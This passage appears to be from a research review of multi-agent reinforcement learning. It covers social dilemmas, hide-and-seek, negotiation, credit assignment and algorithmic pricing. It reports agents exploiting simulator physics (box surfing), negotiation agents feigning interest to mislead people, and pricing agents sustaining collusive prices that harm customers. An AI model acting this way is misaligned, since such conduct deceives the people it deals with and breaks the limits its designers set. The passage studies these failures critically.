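Peace: P = (NT − total steps that agents spend removed) / T

Efficiency is the group's reward per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one of N agents earns everything. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, for example, equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. Sustainability is high when agents are still finding apples late in the episode. Steady collection over 1,000 steps gives about 500, or about 250 if the apples run out halfway. Peace is the average number of agents in play.

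These measures are still in use. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses all four and adds the return of the worst-off agent. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also reports that return, because the most productive groups in its experiments often left one agent with almost nothing.

### How the apples ran out

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. With several agents on a larger map, training passed through three phases.

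Perolat and colleagues call roughly the first 900 episodes the naivety phase. The agents moved at random at first, then gradually learned to head for dense patches of apples. Firing brought them no benefit, so they mostly stopped doing it. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak.

The agents then became so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to recover, and by about step 500 of each episode none were left. As each agent became more skilled at earning its own reward, every agent ended up with less. At the low point, agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

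From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their starting levels. The agents had learned to shoot each other rather than to harvest with restraint. They did so first when apples were scarce and later when apples were plentiful. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were eating at any one time, and the apples lasted the whole episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam and trained new agents, sustainability ended up considerably lower.

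The control supports the explanation that firing preserved the apples by reducing the number of harvesters. Efficiency, which measures total reward, recovered while peace fell, so either score alone would be misleading. Whether the strategy was harmful depends on how much weight we give to the agents that spent time out of play.

In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It learned to guard a small territory, where it harvested sustainably and earned more than the other eleven, which exhausted most of the remaining map. Perolat and colleagues then let all twelve fire and varied the walls. Rewards became more unequal when each region had a single entrance, which made it easy to defend. The first agent to learn to defend a region took most of the apples for a long time, and on a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. On maps with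 several entrances or no walls, being the first to learn gave an agent no lasting advantage. The agents and the scoring rule were the same on every map, so the differences in inequality came from the layout.

### Schelling diagrams, Cleanup and Harvest

A payoff matrix for five agents with two policies each has 32 cells. Perolat and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, which has one line for a player's payoff from cooperating and another for its payoff from defecting, both plotted against the number of other players that cooperate.

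With only two players, each line in the diagram has two points. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player defects, a player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. The line for defecting is therefore higher at both points. In the Stag Hunt, the lines cross because a player gets more by making the same choice as the other player.

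The diagram for the commons game compared policies that fire with policies that do not. After 3,000 episodes, an agent did better by firing no matter how many others refrained, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to fire. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not fire. This is a social dilemma, because some firing helped the group by saving the apples, but individual incentives led agents to fire too much.

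*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used these diagrams to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to any number of players. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must also bring a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. The extended definition drops the condition about taking turns from the two-player version.

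They applied it to two games for five agents, which have since become standard tests:

- In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby, as in the commons game. Cooperation means leaving apples on the tree.
- In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in the water that feeds it. The more waste there is, the fewer apples grow, and above a certain level none do. Each episode starts just above that level. Cooperation means leaving the field to clean the water, which earns nothing directly.

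The beam in both games fines its target instead of removing it. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which people are tempted to take too much of something they share. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which someone has to make a sacrifice to provide something everyone enjoys. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* notes that all agents in Harvest face the same temptation, whereas in Cleanup the cleaners bear the burden and the others benefit.

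Hughes and colleagues trained agents with A3C, a method that uses a critic to guide each agent's policy. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game. To draw the Schelling diagrams, the researchers had to produce cooperators artificially. In Harvest, they changed the environment so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they prevented some agents from cleaning and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. The diagrams therefore describe the incentives between policies that the researchers chose, and agents learning freely may find other policies.

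### What changes when agents share rewards

For years, experiments of this kind needed so much computing time that few groups could repeat them. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine such games to run on graphics processors in *SocialJax*, making training at least 50 times faster. They trained agents mainly with independent PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, using rewards that ranged from purely individual to fully shared.

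For the cases in between, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a game with n agents, agent i then learns from

Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The table gives the mean returns at three settings. In the middle setting, a point earned by a co-player counts half as much as an agent's own. Scores are comparable only within a row.

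| Game | What cooperation involves | Own reward | Half weight on others | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leaving coins of the other agent's colour | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | Leaving apples to regrow | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, with two rooms that have one entrance each | 71 | 311 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, with two entrances per room | 69 | 292 | 342 |
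| Clean Up | Cleaning the river | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | Mining gold together instead of iron alone | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Eating mushrooms that reward the others | 232 | 415 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Giving away tokens, which gain value when given | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collecting "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 260 | 227 |

Agents trained on individual reward scored lowest in every game. In Clean Up they earned nothing, and on the open Harvest map they earned about a sixth of what they earned with a common reward. Mohamed and colleagues also describe independent learners as failing in both games and in a third, Escape Room. In that game, some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever before others can leave.

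Independent learners have failed at Harvest-like or Cleanup-like games with Q-learning, A3C and PPO. Because the failure persists across all three algorithms and disappears when the reward changes, it probably comes from the reward. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) partly attributes the failure to non-stationarity. But the agents with a common reward in SocialJax also faced non-stationarity, with the same algorithm, and they cooperated. Non-stationarity may make cooperation harder to learn, but it can't be the whole explanation. However, all three algorithms ignore how an agent's behaviour affects what its co-players learn.

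A common reward was not always best. In Clean Up, agents scored 1,780 when they kept some individual incentive and 970 under the full common reward. Guo and colleagues see this as consistent with the credit assignment problem that comes with pooled rewards. The runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 340 at the half-weight setting, but the gap between the two scores is larger. Even a quarter weight on others' rewards raised the Clean Up score from 0 to 1,260. On the open Harvest map, the same weight barely raised the score (70 against 67), and agents needed the full common reward to do their best.

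Not every method that trains agents as a team succeeded. Value decomposition networks learn a team value that is the sum of separate estimates for each agent. In Clean Up, agents trained this way cleaned about 14 river tiles, compared with 110 for PPO with a common reward and 9 for PPO with individual rewards.

SocialJax includes its own Schelling diagrams, with agents from common-reward training as cooperators and agents from individual-reward training as defectors. The diagrams showed greed in Clean Up, where an agent did better by staying in the field once at least three others were cleaning, the minimum for apples to grow. The Harvest games showed fear. On the open map, a single defector severely hurt the others by taking the last apple in a patch, which ended regrowth there. But if all the others were cooperating, an agent did better to cooperate too.

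By this measure, universal restraint in Harvest is an equilibrium when agents choose between the two policies, as hunting the stag is in the Stag Hunt, but agents with individual rewards do not reach it. The diagram covers only those two policies, so a third might still exploit a group of cooperators. If none can, the learners are failing to reach an outcome that would be stable once they got there.

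### The stag hunt in a less predictable environment

In Yasir and colleagues' stag hunt, pairs of agents mostly hunted together when the stag moved towards them, but foraged in three of the four versions where it moved at random. In those three versions, the pair's combined reward rarely rose above 4, the reward when both foraged, although hunting together was worth 50. The researchers attribute the worse outcome to the greater complexity of the environment.

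The researchers tested several other explanations. The agents might have needed more time or better training settings, but a search over settings followed by 12,000 rounds of training, instead of 1,000, brought no improvement. The random movement might also have made hunting impossible. To check this, the researchers removed the reward for foraging and added a small penalty for each step, trained the agents for 500 rounds, and then restored the original rewards for another 500. The agents continued to hunt. They could therefore reach a good outcome under the original rewards, but whether they did depended on what they had learned beforehand.

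They then played the hunters and foragers against each other, following the method of Leibo and colleagues. In the version where only the stag's movement was random, the average rewards were:

| | Partner trained to hunt | Partner trained to forage |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained to hunt** | 15.29, 15.26 | 0.49, 1.88 |
| **Trained to forage** | 2.02, 0.24 | 1.98, 1.99 |

This is a stag hunt in which hunting is risk-dominant, under both these measured payoffs and the ones the designers set. With the measured payoffs, hunting is the better choice whenever the partner hunts with a probability above roughly 0.10, and the threshold is below 0.20 in the other two failing versions. This contradicts Yasir and colleagues' conclusion that the agents had settled at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

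They also trained a single controller that moved both agents and received their combined reward. It had no partner to distrust and no conflict of interest, but it still ended up foraging in the same three versions. This suggests that the problem is more likely to be exploration. Two agents moving at random will seldom reach a wandering stag at the same moment, while plants stay still and either agent can find one alone. The agents therefore learn to go for the plants before they are likely to discover joint hunting.

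"Complexity" may also be too broad a name for the cause. The pairs failed when the agents and the stag had fixed starting places and the stag then moved at random, but they succeeded in a version with more randomness, where the stag's starting place was random too. Because the eight versions differ in known ways, other researchers can check the label against the individual results.

### Do the results carry over to larger systems?

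The agents in these experiments act in small grid worlds, and those in the experiments by Leibo and Perolat have only a few dozen units in each network layer. The findings may not hold for larger systems, since even the effect of network size reverses between games. Tests with larger systems have mostly used language models, which differ from the grid agents in several ways besides size.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models on versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. The models had to discover, for example, which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, or when a ripening apple is worth most. Five copies of the same model played together for five rounds of up to 400 steps. They could not communicate, but each kept notes from one round to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in both games. In the Harvest version, every team eventually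 used up all the apples. In the Cleanup version, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning over time.

These models had not learned the games together, so a group can exhaust a shared resource without joint training. The outcome looks like that of the grid agents, but the cause may differ, because a language model's behavior depends on its earlier training and on written instructions. The researchers also tried only three sets of hidden rules per game. When they put five different models in one group, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for apples to grow, though this lowered its own return. In the Harvest version, a single cooperator could not stop the others from exhausting the supply.

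## Simulation experiments with self-play and team rewards

Cleanup and Harvest are social dilemmas because the agents' interests partly conflict. Zero-sum games and teams with a shared reward pose no such dilemma, but agents trained under these simpler rules have still learned strategies their designers did not want.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders face one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

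An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward. After that, hiders get 1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and seekers get the opposite. Nothing in the reward mentions boxes or ramps. The agents learned by self-play, and six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|
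| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | Later still |

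The reward rule stayed the same, but the behaviour that earned reward changed as the opponents learned. Against hiders that only run, a seeker does well by chasing, and fetching a ramp wastes time. Once the hiders are inside a locked shelter, chasing earns −1 at every step, while a seeker that happens to climb a ramp and get inside earns 1. Seekers therefore learn to use ramps, which gives the hiders a reason to move the ramps out of reach. Baker and colleagues call this series of tasks that the agents create for one another an autocurriculum. It comes from the same non-stationarity that removes the convergence guarantee for a single learner.

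Average reward is a poor measure of this process because it may not rise when both sides improve. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked.

### Exploits that the reward did not reveal

The seekers learned to use ramps that the hiders had locked. They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the final strategy, because it seemed to leave the seekers with no way in.

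The seekers were rewarded for seeing the hiders, as the designers intended. The mistake was in the simulated physics, which let an agent move a box while standing on it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that game their training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. Box surfing fits the second description, as do two other exploits that Baker and colleagues mention: hiders fled the play area behind boxes, and agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics.

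In a variant of the game, seekers earned 3 points for each food pellet they collected, hiders lost the same amount, and only the hiders could move during the first half of the episode. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, and the strategy that surprised them did not depend on faulty physics.

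This protected the food, and no rule forbade it. The variant also penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation phase. Without this penalty, the strategy appeared after half as much training. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the strategy took twice as much training to appear, and the hiders learned to push the seekers with a box while staying near the centre themselves. The hiders learned to trap the seekers in all three cases.

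In both games, the exploits directly harmed only a simulated opponent, which the agents were trained to beat. The exploits would matter more to someone who wanted to use the trained policies elsewhere. For example, a robot that had learned box surfing would have a skill that fails outside the simulator.

### What the strategies depended on

The environment affected which strategies appeared. With random walls, the agents went through all six stages even when each team had only one member. Without walls, teams of one to three reached four stages, and agents in one-on-one games reached only two. In those games, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields.

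The results also depended on the learning setup. The critic normally received the whole state. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agents could observe, agents trained with the same computing budget did not progress beyond using ramps. Runs that used much less data per update did not converge. A weak learner can therefore make an environment look free of exploits. A short test can do the same, since box surfing took more than three times as long to appear as the strategy that the designers had expected to be the last.

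*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) revisited hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained AI model. The agents saw only rendered images, acted by writing short programs, and kept written notes between rounds of five games. Hiders built shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used ramps to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games).

As Chi and colleagues point out, this comparison does not measure learning efficiency, because their agents already knew about ramps and walls. The agents may also have seen descriptions of the original experiment during pretraining. The results come from one recorded run, and they show that shelters and ramps can appear under a very different way of learning, but not that the later exploits would appear too.

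### Negotiation and feigned interest

In hide-and-seek, a player can mislead an opponent only through its movements. The agents in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) negotiate in English. Two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole set. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

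The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Lewis and colleagues then trained one agent with reinforcement learning, using its own score as the reward, against a fixed copy of the imitation model. They call this self-play, although only one agent was learning. They had found that the agents' language drifted away from English when both learned.

Some agents also planned ahead. Before each turn, they generated ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and chose the message with the highest expected score. Average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero, were:

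| Agent | Against the imitation model: agent / partner | Against people: agent / partner | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 / 4.2 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning and planning greatly raised the agent's score against the imitation model it had trained with. Against people, its score hardly changed, while the people's average fell from 5.8 to 4.2. The agent often repeated the same demand, which worked better on the imitation model than on people, who were more likely to walk away. People's lower scores therefore resulted partly from the agent training with a partner that gave in too easily.

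Lewis and colleagues also report that their agents "learnt to deceive". They found numerous conversations in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. In their example, only the two hats had value to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person it was negotiating with refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted, so the agent scored 10 points, the most it could get, and the person scored 6.

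Because the researchers knew the private values, they could tell that the books the agent first asked for were worth nothing to it. But they do not report how often this happened, or whether agents trained only to imitate people did it less. Asking for everything is also a common way to open a negotiation, and an agent can learn that it works without modeling what the other player believes.

Some of Lewis and colleagues' agents began a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. The researchers treat this as a language error. They suggest that few people in the human conversations kept negotiating after a message that began this way, so the agents had learned to expect acceptance. The message is misleading, but a statistical association is enough to explain it.

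*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes manipulation as leading an agent to unknowingly adopt policies that are not in its own interest. To apply this to the example, we would need to know what the person would have accepted if the agent had asked only for the hats from the start. The person would have gained 2 more points with one of the hats, but might have accepted the same deal anyway. "Deception" is a reasonable label for the pattern of misleading messages, but the transcripts do not show that the agents reasoned about anyone's beliefs. To find out, we would need tests that vary those beliefs.

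### Lazy agents

Teammates that share a reward gain nothing by misleading each other, but one may still do very little. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) reports this "lazy agent" problem in experiments where a central controller chose the actions of two agents. One agent learned a useful policy while the other stayed largely inactive, because its own exploration got in the first agent's way and lowered the team's reward.

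They illustrate the mechanism with football. Suppose one player scores with 30% of its shots and its teammate with 10%. Each time the weaker player takes a shot that the stronger one could have taken, the team loses 0.2 goals on average. The weaker player learns not to shoot, and so never gets the practice that might have raised its scoring rate to 40%.

Even without the noise that makes a shared reward hard to learn from, a perfect estimate of the weaker player's current effect on the team would discourage that player from shooting. The reward correctly measures how the team is doing now, but it gives no credit for practice that could help later.

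An agent that learns independently from a team reward can also wrongly credit its own last action for a reward that a teammate earned out of its sight.

### Value decomposition and its limits

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to learn the team's expected return as a sum, with one term for each agent:

Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. Training adjusts all the terms to reduce the error between their sum and the team's reward. Afterwards, each agent can act alone by choosing the action that maximizes its own term, because this also maximizes the sum.

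The system isn't told which agent earned a reward. In a game called Fetch, for example, the team gets 3 points when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it delivers one. If agent 2 is about to make a delivery, its observations predict the reward better than agent 1's do, so training tends to assign the expected points to agent 2's term. Sunehag and colleagues plotted the terms and found that agent 2's rose just before a delivery.

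The experiments compared several designs on seven two-player tasks, with ten runs of each design per task. Designs that used value decomposition clearly outperformed both independent learners and the ordinary central controller. Every design had the same tasks and team reward, so the differences came from how the agents learned.

Value decomposition did not always prevent laziness. On a Fetch map with a single corridor, one agent was still lazy until the two agents shared the same network weights, which made whatever one agent learned available to the other. But sharing weights caused problems in a game where one player earned ten times as much per apple as the other. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a shared network receives conflicting signals from different agents as they explore more, and cooperation can collapse.

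A sum also can't represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose two agents earn 1 point for lifting a crate together and nothing if either waits. A sum that gives the right value when both lift and when only one lifts must give −1 when both wait, although the true value is 0. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a learned nonlinear network. According to *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021), these methods still assume that the best joint action combines the actions that look best to each agent separately.

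Some teams do well without dividing credit among their agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites experiments in the computer game StarCraft in which PPO agents with shared weights, trained only on the team reward, did as well as agents trained with methods that estimate each agent's contribution. The hide-and-seek agents also learned from a team reward and divided up the work. Hiders, for example, often brought separate boxes to the same shelter. The agents went through all six stages even with separate networks, though they needed more training.

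The lazy-agent problem persists, and *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) also reports it among language models. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that nobody can recover individual rewards from the team total, so it makes sense to keep them where designers can measure them.

### When each agent works and the group fails

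An agent can also behave correctly by its own standard and still contribute to a group failure. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define an emergent property of a group by the condition

F(π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ πₙ) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

F is true when behaviour meets a specification, πᵢ is agent i's policy, ⊗ combines the policies into one system, and ∧ means "and". The condition holds if every agent meets the specification alone but the group fails to, or if the group meets it even though at least one agent fails to alone.

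They trace harmful cases to a gap between what designers want from the whole system and the reward and observations they give each agent. A group can then satisfy every agent's local specification while violating the global one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supports the general point by formally constructing two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together.

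Altmann and colleagues demonstrate the gap in two small grid worlds. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. It observes only its own position and the position of its nearest target.

In the first grid world, two agents must collect a set of coins as quickly as possible. One agent starts equally far from two coins and may head for the one that its teammate will reach first. If it does, it follows its teammate from coin to coin without collecting any. In the second grid world, two agents start in different rooms, equally far from the only door between the rooms. They reach the door at the same moment and block each other permanently.

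Altmann and colleagues trained these agents separately and put them together only for testing, as might happen with products from different suppliers. Agents that planned their routes without learning failed in the same ways, so the failures don't depend on reinforcement learning and serve only as a comparison for agents trained together.

For the planning agents, the researchers made the cost of a step depend on position, which led the two agents to take different routes. For the learning agents, they changed the agents' targets. In the coin game, a coin counted as farther away if the other agent stood in the path to it. In the two rooms, one agent first had to visit an extra target, so that it reached the door later.

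The changes shortened coin collection by at least four steps on average. They also ended the deadlock, and the learning agents finished in 13 steps. But the researchers designed the changes for these layouts after seeing what went wrong. Only six of the ten training runs for the two-room game converged, and the results leave out the other four.

### Reward, simulator or division of credit?

| Case | Most likely source of the problem | Strength of the evidence |
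|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | The simulator's movement rule | The mechanism is clear, but Baker and colleagues report no retraining with the rule corrected |
| Trapping the seekers | Game rules that let hiders move immobile opponents | The trapping persisted under three versions of the wall penalty |
| Feigned interest in negotiation | A reward for points alone, perhaps helped by a compliant training partner | Transcripts, with no measured rate |
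| Lazy agents | The division of credit | Different designs gave different results on the same tasks with the same team reward |
| Chasing and deadlock | Local rewards and observations that ignored the other agent | Changing either the step costs or the targets removed the failures |

Only the negotiation reward clearly left out things the designers might have wanted to protect, namely honesty and the other player's result. Even in negotiation, a tougher training partner might have made the agents less stubborn without any change to the reward.

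As in the stag hunt, fixing a problem by changing the reward does not prove that the original reward caused it. Baker and colleagues used a 10-point penalty to keep agents inside a play area that they could otherwise leave. Altmann and colleagues ended the same deadlock with new per-step penalties for one kind of agent and an extra target for the other.

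## Pricing algorithms in simulated and real markets

When pricing programs learn to charge more than competition would allow, the harm falls on customers, who are not among the learning agents. Simulations have produced such prices many times, and few researchers dispute the result, but they disagree about what keeps the prices high. Each program may have learned to punish a rival that undercuts it, as in the trigger strategies that can sustain a cartel. Or the programs may never have learned that undercutting is profitable. Customers pay the same in both cases, but a remedy that removes the threat of punishment would not help in the second.

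### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Most of the dispute concerns one simulated market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning agents repeatedly set prices for two competing products. The quantity that agent i sells in each period is

qᵢ = e^((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [ e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here pᵢ is the agent's price and aᵢ is the quality of its product, set to 2 for both agents. The parameter μ, set to 0.25, measures how different the products are, and a₀, set to 0, measures the appeal of buying neither. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the agent's reward is its profit, (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

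If the agents met only once, in equilibrium both would charge the competitive price of about 1.473 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each. For two separate agents, the choice between charging 1.925 and 1.66 is a prisoner's dilemma. If only one agent cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, it earns 0.41 and its rival earns 0.20, but if both cut, each earns 0.29.

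The agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Before each choice, they see both prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. Each agent keeps a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each state. After each period, it applies the Q-learning update given earlier only to the entry for the state it saw and the price it charged, with its profit as the reward.

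In the main experiment the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor γ is 0.95. At first the agents pick prices at random. The probability of a random choice falls to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends when neither agent's policy has changed for 100,000 periods in a row.

A collusion index puts the resulting prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly):

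index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

An average price of 1.775, for example, gives 0.302/0.452, or about 0.67. Calvano and colleagues use a similar index based on profits, which they call the profit gain. Profits flatten out near the monopoly price, so the two indices give different values. When both agents charge 1.775, the profit gain is about 0.86.

The profit gain averaged 85% over 1,000 training sessions. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had instructed the agents to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

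### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not show that firms are punishing one another. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce and raised prices by restricting output. Firms that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more, although they could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment.

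To look for such a scheme, they waited until each trained pair's prices had settled, then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period to whatever level earned the most against the rival's current price. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the agent that had made the cut returned to its own learned policy in the next period.

After one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price by about 13% in the next period, whether the cut was large or small. If both agents had settled at 1.78, for example, the rival would drop to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent forced to cut earned a lower discounted profit than if it had kept its price.

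Other results also suggested that the agents were punishing price cuts. After one agent was forced to cut its price slightly, both agents dropped their prices below the forced level before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting fits a price war but not a system drifting back to its resting point. Across different settings for learning and exploration, deeper price cuts by the rival were correlated with higher profits (0.76). Prices stayed close to competitive levels when punishment could not work. The profit gain fell to 16% when γ was 0.35, and it was also small for agents that could not see past prices.

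They also checked whether each agent's policy was a best response to the other's during normal play. Both policies were best responses in about half of the sessions, and the average shortfall was only 0.2%.

### High prices without punishment

Several researchers have proposed explanations that don't involve punishment. Abada and Lambin (2023), for instance, attribute the high prices to poor exploration. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, see no need to assume that the algorithms are sophisticated. An agent learns the value of undercutting only by trying it, and it learns little from a random cut while the rival's prices are also random. By the time the rival's prices have settled, the agent has almost stopped experimenting.

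Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the agent has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) used a "synchronous" rule, under which the agent also updates its estimates for all the other prices, using what each would have earned in that period. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports that this rule brought prices down to the competitive level for agents that maximize only immediate profit. The market and the reward stayed the same, so the learning algorithm must have affected prices in that setting.

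Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analyze how faulty estimates can keep two agents choosing the same action. Their example is an investment game in which two agents each have 2 dollars and can either keep the money or put it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g and then split equally. With g = 1.8, each agent gets 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, it gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8. Each agent therefore earns more by keeping its money, whatever the other does, and the agents cannot retaliate because they have no memory of earlier rounds.

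Even so, they spend most of their time investing. While both invest, an occasional random test of keeping pays 3.8, so the estimate for keeping rises until one agent switches. The other soon follows, and both then earn 2. The estimate for keeping falls fast because they keep their money almost every round. They rarely try investing, so its estimate hardly moves and still reflects the time when both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both go back to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

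For agents that start with identical estimates and choose at random with a fixed probability ε, they prove that such cooperation can last if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The limit is two thirds for g = 1.8 and about 0.18 for g = 1.2. The effect disappears if the agents update all their estimates at the same speed, which fits the result from synchronous updating. But spontaneous coupling may explain only part of the original pricing result, because the agents without memory in that experiment set almost competitive prices.

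Chica and colleagues provide a proof for agents that do remember the last period's prices. In their model, the agents experiment for a limited time and then always charge the price with the highest estimate. Suppose both have just charged a high price that earns each of them 0.32 per period. If they keep charging it, the estimate for that price moves towards

0.32 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.4

The other estimates for that state do not change, because the agents no longer try those prices. If the high price has the highest estimate when experimentation ends, and 6.4 also exceeds every other estimate, both agents will charge the high price forever. Neither agent has punished the other, and the estimate for undercutting may be far too low.

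The proof also shows that learning can reach such a state with positive probability, even when every estimate starts at zero. This part relies on a sequence in which all firms happen to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase. With 15 prices, two agents choosing at random would both pick a given price only once in 225 periods on average, so a long run of such periods would be extremely rare. The proof therefore shows that lock-in is possible but does not establish how common it is. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the price the agents lock in depends on which prices they happened to try. Chica and colleagues also describe tables that would produce real trigger strategies, so their proof does not rule out learned punishment.

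### What happens with a new partner

If agents have learned to punish undercutting, they should also punish it when paired with a new rival. Calvano and colleagues tested this by re-pairing trained agents from different sessions while letting them continue to learn. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) ran a stricter test, with learning switched off, in a similar market with 20 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the stricter test on a larger scale with 15 prices.

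| Study | Learning after re-pairing | Measure | Original partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On | Profit gain | 85% | About 20% at first, then rising |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | Profit gain | 70–87% | Competitive on average |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | Price index | 0.669 | 0.134 |

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each policy fits the partner it trained with. Two pairs of agents can settle on the same high price but respond very differently when something disturbs it, so agents taken from different pairs have incompatible responses.

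Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each agent see only its own last price. Where costs were high, the agents still learned to charge high prices, and these prices now persisted when the agents were given new partners. An agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot respond directly when the rival undercuts it, so this coordination does not depend on detecting defectors. Because it depends on how the firms design their programs, the researchers advise competition authorities to watch for firms that coordinate on design.

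The collapse also affects how likely the simulated result is in practice. The agents in this study needed more than two million periods on average to settle, which would take years if each period lasted a few minutes. A firm would probably train its program in a simulation first, against a partner that it will never meet in the market. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their agents and let them keep learning, the agents settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, but this still took tens of thousands of periods. In a market, the program would be setting prices for real customers during those periods.

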